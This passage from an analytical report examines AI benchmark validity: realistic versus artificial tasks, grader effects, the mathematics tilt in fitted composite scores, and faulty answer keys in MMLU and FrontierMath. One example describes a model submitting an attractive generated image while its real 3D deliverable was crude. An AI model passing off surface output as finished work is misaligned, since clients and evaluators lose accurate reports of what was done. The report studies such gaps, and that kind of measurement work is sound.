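| Size | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 240 projects from 23 kinds of freelance work |
| Typical result | Reports, spreadsheets and slides | Designs, 3D models, video and audio |
| Context | Only the necessary files, plus web search | Only the necessary files, plus web search |
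| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Grading | Experts choose the better of two results or call a tie | Evaluators judge whether a client would accept the result |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

Context explains little of the gap, because both benchmarks supply a clean set of files. Both therefore leave out the same part of office work. Clean files are more realistic for the RLI, since a freelancer usually starts with a brief and a few attachments.

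Project length is unlikely to be a cause of the RLI's low scores, although Brand and Burnham earlier gave it as a partial explanation. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* compared success rates for shorter and longer projects and found that they stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a person would need increased. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

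The choice of tasks is a better explanation. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which language models do well. Mazeika and colleagues needed projects that evaluators could inspect in a web viewer, so the RLI leans towards images, animation and 3D design. They excluded back-end programming for the same reason, which probably lowered the scores too, because programming is one of the models' strengths. They also left out projects that involve talking to a client.

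Grading probably explains less of the gap between the two scores than it might seem to. In both benchmarks, people compare the model's work with a professional's. An RLI evaluator passes the work if it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's did and a reasonable client would accept it. Few of the early failures look like borderline decisions. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* attributes 45.6% of them to amateurish quality, 35.7% to incomplete work, such as a truncated video, and 17.6% to corrupt, empty or unusable files, with some projects failing in more than one way. A more lenient client would still reject most of these. Scale Labs also reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but two people who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree on about 94% of them.

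The Decoder suspects that neat layout swayed GDPval's graders. Its article *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons involving PowerPoint files, and that GPT-5 did much better on spreadsheets than on plain text. But the file types belong to different tasks, so the pattern could have other causes. To properly separate the effects of task choice and grading, someone would have to grade one benchmark's results by the other's method.

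The effect of this disagreement on a composite score depends on how the scores are combined. In a weighted average, replacing GDPval with the RLI would have lowered GPT-5.2's score on that component by almost 70 points. A fitted scale would treat most of the gap as a difference in difficulty. If both benchmarks had a slope of 0.17 per ECI point, the fit would rate the RLI about 27 ECI points harder than GDPval, and GPT-5.2's position on the scale could stay the same. A fitted scale can therefore rank models sensibly using unrealistic tasks if the same models do well on realistic ones.

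The gap has since narrowed quickly. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% on the RLI, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic published scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Projects that looked out of reach for AI in late 2025 were evidently achievable within a year, so the earlier 2.5% figure was not a lasting limit.

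Some of the increase up to July came from a better setup. The early tests had a one-hour limit and little professional software installed. The July tests allowed 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the first one's work. The budget rose from $30 per project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because of its higher prices. A better setup didn't guarantee a high score, since Opus 4.5 scored only 3.75% with an improved scaffold and a longer time limit. But the published scores don't show how much of the later gain came from the models.

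The 74% for GDPval in the table is the score of GPT-5.2 Pro, which won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* covers more recent models, with Elo ratings of 1866 for Claude Opus 5.5, 1857 for Muse Wonder Full and 1856 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The three are practically level, since a ten-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons under the usual Elo formula. These ratings can't be compared with the RLI's percentages. When Brand and Burnham examined GDPval-AA, it used an AI model as the judge and compared models only with each other, not with the professionals' work.

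### The same work under a different grader

Two benchmarks usually differ in many ways at once, so a cleaner test keeps the work fixed and changes only the grader. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues (reported faults or requested changes) from 12 open-source projects. The model writes a patch, and automatic tests determine whether it passes. In the actual projects, maintainers decide whether to merge a patch into the main code.

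In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The patches covered 95 issues and came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. Almost all had passed the tests, and METR counted patches that failed as rejected. To check this assumption, the maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches covering 27 issues and found only one issue where a valid patch had failed the tests.

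Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%. For example, if maintainers approved 34% of a model's patches, METR reported 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' approval rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 35 points. Even allowing for their inconsistency, the reviewers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some patches had bad style or ignored the project's conventions. Others had faults that the tests missed, such as breaking other code or failing to solve the problem. GPT-5's code quality was clearly worse than that of the Anthropic models, so changing the grader could affect the models' ranking as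 well as their scores.

The evidence about trends is much weaker. Approval rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that were the best when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is consistent with no difference.

The review also differed from real practice. Maintainers worked on old issues without the usual automatic checks, and METR told them to overlook missing tests. The models had one attempt and received no comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The 24 points are best read as the gap between passing the tests and being ready to merge at the first attempt, for models up to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

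The RLI provides a second comparison of this kind, with an AI judge in place of the human evaluators. The Center for AI Safety built an agent that opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the model's work. The Center set the agent's threshold so that the pass rate for four earlier models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. On newer models, the agent passed far too many projects. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%.

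For example, in a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the room, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its actual 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge notices this only by opening the 3D file in the right software.

The AI judge still put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it greatly overstated their progress. From the earlier models to Opus 4.8, the pass rate rose by about 16 points according to the judge and by about 5 according to people.

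The pass mark matters as well as who does the grading. Epoch AI has tested models on its own regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, by the standards it applies to staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met about 65% of the grading criteria on average. Work at that level may save a colleague hours, or the colleague may have to redo it. A follow-up with six models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none met the standard for an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. One small organisation's work is a narrow sample, but these results are direct evidence against treating a top composite score as readiness for a job.

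### Whether benchmark gains appear in output

If benchmark gains reflect useful ability, more finished work should eventually follow. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked for this in software and found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Counting code would greatly overstate the increase in finished software.

The gap between 180% and 30% could arise even if the code is good. Suppose that writing code takes 36% of the work on a release, and design, review and testing take the rest. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, a release takes 77% as long as before, and a team can make 30% more releases. The real figures may have other causes, but the example shows that a large gain on one task can produce a modest gain in output even when the model does that task perfectly.

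METR found a more surprising result in early 2025. Open-source developers worked more slowly with AI than without it, even though the best models of the time could resolve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers' later rejections make the slowdown somewhat less surprising, since a developer has to find and fix the problems that tests miss.

Estimates of AI's effect on the wider economy are small. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, summarises a survey of executives in which 78% of firms used AI. Respondents estimated that AI had added 0.2 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over the past three years, and expected it to add 0.6 points a year over the next three. Because these figures are executives' estimates, they are weak evidence about productivity and even weaker evidence about what models can do.

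None of these studies measures the limit of a model's ability, because output also depends on who adopts the tools, how well they use them, how much work has to wait for human approval, and whether customers want more of the product. A study of the past three years also mostly covers models that developers have since replaced. According to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task. A model that could do the whole task would add nothing more to output until they changed that habit. Small effects in the field are a good reason to doubt claims about present economic impact, but they don't show that a model lacks the ability a benchmark tested.

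### The case for artificial tasks

Realistic tests are expensive. At the July budget limits, running all 240 RLI projects could cost up to $12,000 for most models and $36,000 for Fable 5, not including the cost of having trained evaluators review the results. Scale Labs acknowledges that this makes frequent testing difficult. A composite score that covers hundreds of models has to rely mostly on cheaper tests.

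Artificial tasks are also easier to repeat and to interpret. The answer to a mathematics problem doesn't change from year to year, but some realistic tasks become outdated. About 5% of GDPval's tasks are set at a time that has now passed. One requires a forecast of the energy market for the first half of 2025, and a model with web search can now look up what happened.

Some realistic difficulties make it harder to tell which ability a score measures. For example, one OSWorld task is to align "the first textbox" on a slide where several text boxes form a group, and Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether anyone could reasonably work out what that meant. Workers receive vague instructions too, and guessing correctly is a useful skill, but a model that fails such a task may still be able to use the presentation software.

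Unrealistic settings can also understate a model's ability. Professional programs such as Photoshop don't run on the Linux machines used for the RLI, so models have to use less capable substitutes. In the early command-line tests, the scaffold steered models towards a video generator that often garbled text, which lowered their scores. APEX-Agents gives the model 79 tools, many of which repackage ordinary Python software under an unfamiliar syntax. Brand and Burnham suspect that the same models would do better in a plain coding scaffold such as Claude Code. Correcting a composite score for lack of realism therefore requires evidence about the direction of the error on each benchmark, because subtracting a fixed amount from every score would make some of them less accurate.

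## Measuring the tilt towards mathematics and reasoning

Ho and colleagues say that the benchmarks behind their scale probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, but they don't estimate by how much. The measured tilt differs greatly depending on whether one counts benchmarks, counts questions, or works out how much each subject influences the final score.

### Counting benchmarks

The simplest method is to sort the benchmarks by subject. Ho and colleagues give a total of 38 in their text but list 39 in their tables. Four of the 39, or about 10%, are purely mathematical: GSM8K, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems written by mathematicians. That share does not look like much of a tilt towards mathematics.

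Of the five benchmarks that Epoch AI ran itself, however, three are mathematical. Epoch AI tested many of the same models on these five, while scores from outside sources are patchier. Mathematics therefore probably had a larger share of the scores than of the benchmarks. (These figures describe the collection in late 2025, before it grew to 59.)

Reasoning is harder to count because developers use the word loosely. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) found 231 benchmarks in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. One was LiveCodeBench, which its creators describe as a test of coding. Only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way, and DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have all presented it as a test of reasoning.

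Even the share of benchmarks that test mathematics depends on how they are counted. Of the 15 most popular benchmarks in the announcements, four (27%) are purely mathematical, while ten (67%) have at least some mathematical content, according to Baack and colleagues. They also report that mathematics makes up 41.7% of the 24 subject labels they gave to the 15 benchmarks. One of the ten is GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that are 47% chemistry, 43% physics and 10% biology. It counts as mathematical only because answering the questions can involve calculation.

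### Looking inside mixed exams

Counting benchmarks can hide a large tilt, because it treats a mixed exam as neutral. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions from more than a hundred subjects. According to Baack and colleagues, 41% of the questions are on mathematics and 9% are on the humanities and social sciences combined. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) say in *Humanity's Last Exam* that they deliberately favoured world-class mathematics problems because these test reasoning skills useful in many fields.

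Their scores by subject show how much this can matter. On the questions without images, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 13.4% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.5%. But o3-mini scored much higher in mathematics than in any other subject except physics.

| Text-only HLE questions | o3-mini (high) | DeepSeek-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 18.6% | 9.1% |
| Humanities and social science | 5.2% | 10.4% |
| All questions, as published | 13.4% | 8.5% |
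| Eight subject groups weighted equally | 10.0% | 8.5% |
| Seven groups weighted equally, without mathematics | 8.8% | 8.5% |

Giving the exam's eight subject groups equal weight cuts o3-mini's lead to 1.5 points, and leaving out mathematics almost removes it. Some of the groups are small (engineering has 4% of the questions), so the figures in the last two rows are rough. Still, most of o3-mini's lead on this general exam came from the mathematics questions.

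Mathematics makes up a smaller share when the questions of several exams are pooled. Baack and colleagues classified 42,208 questions from five popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning, including HLE, and found that 10.4% were mathematics, compared with 7.3% for law and 3.1% for art and design. This share is low because HLE supplies only about 6% of the questions. A fitted scale, however, uses one score per benchmark, so HLE can count as much as an exam several times its size.

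Subject labels also don't show which abilities a question requires. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rate 16,108 benchmark items on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and knowledge of the social sciences. Many benchmarks required abilities other than the ones their developers meant to test, or had too few items at some difficulty levels. A law exam, for example, can largely test logic, so replacing mathematics questions with law questions may change the mix of abilities less than the mix of subjects.

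### Working out the effective weight

In a weighted average, the developers set each benchmark's weight. In a fitted scale nobody sets it, but it can be derived from the equation. Suppose the fit already has every benchmark's difficulty and slope, and only has to find one model's capability, C. Least squares chooses the C that minimises

Σ (s − p)², where p = σ(α(C − D))

Here s is the model's actual score on a benchmark, p is the score that the curve predicts, and the sum runs over all the benchmarks the model took. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to C is zero, which gives

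Σ g(s − p) = 0, where g = α·p(1 − p)

The quantity g is the steepness of the curve at the model's position. If one score rises by a small δ, the estimate of C rises by approximately gδ/Σg². The denominator is the same for every benchmark, so a score moves the estimate in proportion to its g. We can therefore define a benchmark's effective weight for a model as its share of the total g.

A steep slope and a predicted score near 50% make g large. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. In this invented example, a model has scores on four benchmarks from different fields.

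| Benchmark | Slope per ECI point | Predicted score | g | Effective weight | Effect of scoring 5 points higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 0.20 | 50% | 0.050 | 52% | +0.73 ECI points |
| Coding | 0.10 | 50% | 0.025 | 26% | +0.37 |
| Office work | 0.10 | 80% | 0.016 | 17% | +0.24 |
| Law | 0.10 | 95% | 0.005 | 5% | +0.07 |

Mathematics makes up a quarter of the benchmarks but has over half of the effective weight, ten times as much as law. It has this much weight because its benchmark has a steep curve and the model happens to be in the middle of it, not because anyone decided that mathematics was more important.

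The weight of each domain on a fitted scale also differs from model to model. For a model about 15 ECI points stronger, the predicted scores would be 95% in mathematics, 81% in coding, 95% in office work and 99% in law. Mathematics would then have 31% of the effective weight and coding 49%. Old, saturated benchmarks such as GSM8K have almost no influence on where today's leading models are placed, however many the collection includes. The domain mix for those models depends on which subjects the unsaturated benchmarks cover.

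The number of scores a benchmark has also matters, because the real fit estimates difficulties and slopes along with capabilities. Every score adds one squared error to the sum. A benchmark with 100 scores helps place 100 models and, through them, the other benchmarks those models were tested on. A benchmark with ten scores has much less influence on the overall scale, even if it has a large effective weight for those ten models.

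This derivation is for the least-squares method, and the Bayesian fit that Epoch AI now uses may not give exactly the same weights. But Epoch AI still describes the ECI as giving more weight to the benchmarks that carry the most signal. This weighting is a sensible way to estimate one shared ability precisely. If the subjects require different abilities, however, it also makes each subject's influence on the score depend on the shapes of the curves.

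The way developers group questions into benchmarks can also change the weights. Suppose a model has taken one mathematics benchmark, which alone would place it at 160, and one law benchmark, which alone would place it at 150. If the two have equal effective weight, the estimate is about 155. Suppose someone then divides the mathematics questions at random into two benchmarks of equal difficulty, and the model gets the same score on both. The sum now contains the mathematics term twice, which doubles the weight of mathematics relative to law and moves the estimate to about (160 + 160 + 150)/3, or 156.7, even though the model hasn't answered any new questions.

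Ho and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and real benchmarks provide close examples. OTIS Mock AIME combines two years of problems in one benchmark, whereas developers usually report the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a US school mathematics competition, as two. FrontierMath appears in the ECI data as two benchmarks, one for Tiers 1–3 and one for the harder Tier 4. This division is less arbitrary than a random one because the two parts distinguish between models at different levels. Fitting individual questions instead of whole benchmarks would remove the problem, but few developers publish results for each question, and the largest exams would gain far more influence.

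### Where the tilt comes from

Mathematics is easy to test. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it instantly, whereas marking a legal memo takes a lawyer or a trusted AI judge. Baack and colleagues point out that benchmark developers can also reuse annual competitions, which come with established marking rules. Coding has similar advantages, which helps explain why its share of benchmarks is large relative to its share of jobs.

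The same preference shapes exams open to every subject. Phan and colleagues offered $500,000 in prizes and accepted questions from any academic field, but they required short, easily verified answers and banned open-ended questions. A historian can meet these rules with a question about an obscure date, but it will not resemble much of a historian's work. The rules exclude less of a mathematician's work, since many mathematical problems have short, definite answers.

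People who assemble a composite score then choose from the benchmarks that already exist. When Ho and colleagues collected their data, Epoch AI ran only benchmarks that were easy to run. Epoch AI's equation requires scores between 0 and 1, so it also leaves out benchmarks scored by Elo rating, such as WebDev Arena, where people compare websites built by two models. Both rules are reasonable, but they make it harder to include work that people have to judge.

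Developers' announcements add to the tilt. AIME 2025 appeared in 46.8% of the announcements that Baack and colleagues analysed, more than any other benchmark. The tenth most frequent benchmark appeared in 24.5%, and 63.2% of all the benchmarks were used by only one developer. A composite score that relies on published results will therefore include many results for competition mathematics and few for most other things. Epoch AI's own tests in Ho and colleagues' data could offset developers' selective reporting, but they could still increase the tilt because three of their five benchmarks are in mathematics.

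The tilt may be shrinking. During 2025, developers featured mathematics, coding and general reasoning less often in their announcements, and agent tasks more often. They used 14 mathematics benchmarks from 2024 but only eight from 2025. All 12 of the benchmarks they used for strategic planning, a skill that agents need, were from 2025.

### The defence that benchmarks agree

This tilt matters little if the same models do well on everything, because a composite score made mostly of mathematics would then rank models in nearly the same order as one made mostly of law. Good evidence supports a weaker version of this claim.

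Epoch AI compared model rankings on 17 benchmarks, every pair of which had at least five models in common. Rankings agreed almost as well between benchmarks in different categories (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) as between benchmarks in the same category, with median rank correlations of 0.68 and 0.79 respectively. The methods text on Epoch AI's page swaps these two figures, apparently by mistake.

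If scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the rank correlation of 0.79 within a category means that two benchmarks put about one pair of models in five in opposite orders. The correlation of 0.68 across categories means that they do so for about one pair in four. Switching to a benchmark from another category therefore adds only a little disagreement.

Including both old and new models inflates these figures, as it does the correlations between occupation benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks rank nine models, three each from 2021, 2023 and 2025. Both rank every newer model above every older one, but they rank the three models from each year in opposite orders.

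| | 2021 models | 2023 models | 2025 models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rank on benchmark 1 | 9, 8, 7 | 6, 5, 4 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Rank on benchmark 2 | 7, 8, 9 | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 |

The rank correlation over all nine models is 0.80, slightly higher than Epoch AI's median for benchmarks in the same category. But the two benchmarks rank every pair of models from the same year differently, and these are the pairs that someone choosing a model usually has to compare.

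Two correlations can differ partly because the models tested span different ranges of release dates. In Epoch AI's data, METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), while Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024. Correlations based on very few models are also unreliable. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would reach a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time by chance.

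A larger gap in the defence is that it covers only fields with benchmarks. Agreement between scores in mathematics, coding and reasoning can't show how models rank in management or legal work if hardly anyone tests them there. Refitting a composite score after dropping benchmarks at random has the same limitation, because the remaining benchmarks come from the same tilted collection.

The cause of this agreement determines how far it extends to untested fields. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham describes two possibilities. One is that a single underlying ability drives performance everywhere, so improving it improves everything. The other is that models have many unrelated abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them. Benchmark scores would rise together in both cases, but in the second, a field that developers neglect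 could stay behind while the composite score rises. Burnham suggests testing models on a kind of task that is unusual for them and absent from their training data, but outsiders don't know what those data contain.

### Evidence for more than one ability

Burnham also looked for patterns that a single ability doesn't explain. He used the ECI data for benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled in missing scores from the nearest matches in the data. He then ran a principal components analysis, which finds weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for as much of the variation between models as possible.

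The largest component accounted for about half of the variation. All its weights were positive, so it can be read as general capability, and its largest weights were similar, ranging from 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond. The second component was only just larger than expected from random data. Its weights were positive for agent tasks, such as office work in a simulated company (0.42) and operating a computer (0.35), and negative for understanding video (−0.35) and FrontierMath Tier 4 (−0.26). The five models with the highest values on this component were all versions of Claude, so Burnham called it "Claudiness".

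This is weak evidence on its own, because the component is of borderline significance and depends partly on filled-in scores. But it fits Ho and colleagues' finding that Claude models did better than their own analysis predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench. The two analyses use largely the same data, so neither independently confirms the other. If the pattern is real, a composite score that gives more weight to mathematics and less to agent tasks will lower Claude models' scores relative to those of their rivals.

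Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, on the same scale as its general index. Each requires at least two benchmarks in its field. In Epoch AI's example, a model that scores 160 for mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. Comparing the indices is a quick way to check for a tilt. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, led on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering.

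The imbalance is larger than the difference between the two numbers, because the mathematics benchmarks are also part of the general index. If mathematics had 30% of the effective weight in the example, the model would need to score about 153 on the other benchmarks to get 155 overall. Its mathematics score would then be about seven points above the rest instead of five. The software index overlaps with the general one in the same way, while the cybersecurity index also uses many benchmarks of its own. This check is only possible for fields in which Epoch AI has an index.

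Data from a much larger set of models support the idea of a general ability combined with narrower ones. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from more than 4,000 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. It compared six statistical descriptions of how the answers are related by testing how well each predicted answers that were not used to fit it. It measured accuracy by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

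| Description of the models' abilities | Accuracy on unseen answers (AUC) |
| --- | --- |
| One general ability | 0.90 |
| A separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.95 |
| One general ability plus one for each benchmark | 0.95 |

A description based on separate, unrelated abilities predicts unseen answers just as well as the combined description, but it doesn't explain why scores on different benchmarks are correlated. The combined description does both. A single general ability already predicts well, which helps explain why composite scores work at all, but each benchmark also measures something of its own. Some questions were still more closely related than the combined description could explain.

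Many of the 4,000 models are modified versions of a few openly available ones, so the result may not carry over to the leading commercial models. The number of abilities that such studies find also depends on which models and benchmarks they include. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three abilities (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another from the same year that found only one.

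The part of a benchmark score that doesn't reflect general ability may not reflect the benchmark's subject either. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. They borrowed two tests from the social sciences. Benchmarks of the same concept should rank models similarly (convergent validity), and they should agree less with benchmarks of different concepts (discriminant validity).

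The capability benchmarks generally passed the first test but not the second. Rankings agreed as closely between knowledge and reasoning benchmarks as within each group, and only summarisation differed. This supports the defence on the balance between knowledge and reasoning. Safety benchmarks often failed even the first test. When scored by accuracy, the social bias benchmark BBQ produced rankings closer to those of reasoning benchmarks than to those of other bias benchmarks.

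Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal that used three formats: multiple choice, free answers marked by exact match, and free answers marked by an AI judge. They estimated that sharing a format increased two benchmarks' agreement about twice as much as sharing a stated concept did (0.275 against 0.138). The clearest divide was between benchmarks with an AI judge and all the others.

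Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability before comparing concepts, so it could be hiding a real difference between knowledge and reasoning. They also tested only single questions with automatic scoring, which leaves out agent tasks, where Burnham's second component appeared. Despite these limits, the result on format suggests that balancing subjects is not enough. If a composite score replaced half of its mathematics questions with multiple-choice questions about law, it would have a better mix of subjects but still include no legal work that someone had to read and judge.

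## Finding wrong answers in question-and-answer benchmarks

If a question's reference answer is wrong, the benchmark marks correct responses as wrong and gives points to models that make the same mistake as the question's author. Reviewers have found faults in benchmarks ranging from school arithmetic to research mathematics, at rates from a few percent to over 40%. These rates depend partly on how the reviewers looked for faults and what they counted as one.

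### How to audit a benchmark

An audit to estimate a benchmark's error rate starts with a random sample of items. If reviewers find 10 faulty items in a sample of 100, the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 17%. Finding 40 in a sample of 400 narrows the range to between 7% and 13%. Errors cluster in particular subjects, so the sample should include enough items from each subject.

Experts then solve the sampled items without seeing the answer key. Someone who has seen the key tends to look for reasons why it is right, especially if a plausible explanation accompanies it. But solving items from scratch is slow. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* estimates that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take several days. At five hours each, solving all 350 problems in the original set once would take 1,750 hours, or about a working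 year.

Models can reduce the amount of checking that experts have to do. Auditors run several strong models on every item and flag those on which the models agree with each other but not with the key. Models trained on similar text can share a mistake, so experts still need to check the flagged items. Models can also agree with a wrong key, so some of the unflagged items need checking too. Suppose auditors flag 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 items, and experts confirm faults in 150 of them. The experts then check a random 100 of the other 800 and find five more faulty items. This suggests that about 40 of the 800 are faulty, so the estimate for the whole benchmark is 190 items, or 19%. Counting only the confirmed flags would give 15%.

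Experts will disagree about some items, so the audit needs a rule for settling these cases. It might count an item as faulty if any reviewer objects, or only if a second expert agrees. It can also let the question's author defend the answer. A stricter rule for accepting objections produces a lower error rate from the same reviews.

The last step is to sort the faults by kind, because they affect scores differently.

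| Fault | Example | Effect on scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answer key | A chemistry answer that published measurements contradict | Right answers lose points, and one particular mistake gains them |
| Ambiguous question | A question about the rarest noble gas on Earth that doesn't say whether atoms made in a laboratory count | The score depends on which reading the model picks |
| Missing information | A geometry problem without its diagram | Only a guess or a memorised answer can score |
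| Faulty grader | A program that rejects 0.5 because the key has 1/2 | Right answers lose points, depending on how the model writes them |

The noble gas question, from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), is about the year 2002. Its listed answer is oganesson. Laboratories have made only five atoms of this element, and it may not be a gas.

The kind of fault also determines the cost of repairing it. After correcting a key or a grader, the developers can rescore the answers they have saved. If they reword a question or restore a diagram, they have to run every model on it again. (Faulty graders are a particular problem in coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench.)

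### MMLU and the platinum benchmarks

MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, was for years the standard test of a model's general knowledge. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) reports an expert check of 100 questions from each subject and estimates that 6.5% of all MMLU questions contain an error. The corrected sample is known as MMLU-Redux. In virology, 57% of the checked questions had errors. Virology is such a small part of MMLU that this hardly affects the overall score, but anyone using the virology score to judge a model's medical knowledge would be badly misled.

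An error rate of 6.5% in MMLU's questions mattered little when models scored 50%. Models now score above 90%, as the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Leading models therefore miss fewer than 10% of the questions, and faulty questions could easily account for most of those misses.

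Faulty questions are concentrated among those that models get wrong, and Vendrow and colleagues (2025) used this to save work. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, they ran leading models on questions from 15 older benchmarks, including GSM8K, and inspected by hand the questions on which any model disagreed with the answer key. They corrected or removed the faulty ones and called the results "platinum benchmarks". If 5% of a benchmark's questions are faulty and a model solves 95% of the sound ones, the model fails on up to 5% of all questions because of faults and on about another 5% through its own mistakes. An auditor who reads only the failures would therefore find faults in up to about half of them, compared with one in 20 questions in a random sample.

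Leading models still made genuine mistakes on elementary arithmetic problems in the cleaned benchmarks. In the original versions, readers couldn't tell these mistakes from bad questions and could easily assume that the models had reached the limit of the test. The method misses some faulty questions, since nobody inspects a question if every model gives the same wrong answer as the key.

### FrontierMath

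Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath's problems, and early reviews suggested that roughly 5% to 10% were faulty. In a notice dated 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid. People then reviewed the problems, and version 2 came out on 12 June.

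| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

Tier 4, which consists of research-level problems, had a slightly lower share of faulty problems than the easier tiers. But Epoch AI removed 14% of Tier 4 problems, compared with under 2% of the others. A research-level problem may be harder to fix when its solution is wrong, because finding the right answer can be a research project in itself.

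The final figure of 42% is four to eight times the early estimates. Some of the increase may come from counting differently, since 42% covers every problem with an error that Epoch AI addressed, while the one-third figure in the May notice counted only fatal errors. But even a third is far above 10%, so the early reviews must have missed many serious faults. Reading a long proof is a weak check, because a reader can follow each step and overlook the same special case as the author. A strong model can attempt the problem from scratch several times, and reviewers can compare its answers with the key. Few models could do this for FrontierMath problems when the benchmark came out in 2024.

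Epoch AI audited its own benchmark, with OpenAI as its funder, and OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the problem set. An independent audit would be more convincing. But Epoch AI had little to gain by exaggerating its own benchmark's faults, so its interests give no reason to think the 42% figure is too high.

Scores rose sharply with the new version. Tech Jack Solutions reports that in April 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro, the more powerful version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 52% on Tiers 1–3 and 40% on Tier 4, but it does not establish whether Epoch AI or OpenAI ran the tests. On version 2, the standard GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

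The corrections could explain roughly 25 of the 35 points between 40% and 75%. Suppose that right answers to all 19 faulty Tier 4 problems were marked wrong, and that a model solves repaired problems as often as sound ones. A model that scored 40% on the old set then solved about 65% of the sound problems (0.40 divided by 0.62, the share of problems that were sound), and it should score about 65% on the new set. The other ten points amount to about four of the 41 non-public Tier 4 problems in version 2, which could easily be due to luck or to a difference in how the two models were run.

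The corrections explain much less of the progress made by Anthropic's models. The Decoder compares Fable 5's score of 88% with a score below 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 in early 2026. By the same calculation, corrections could have raised a score of 10% to only about 16%, so nearly all of the rise to 88% must come from better models or better test conditions.

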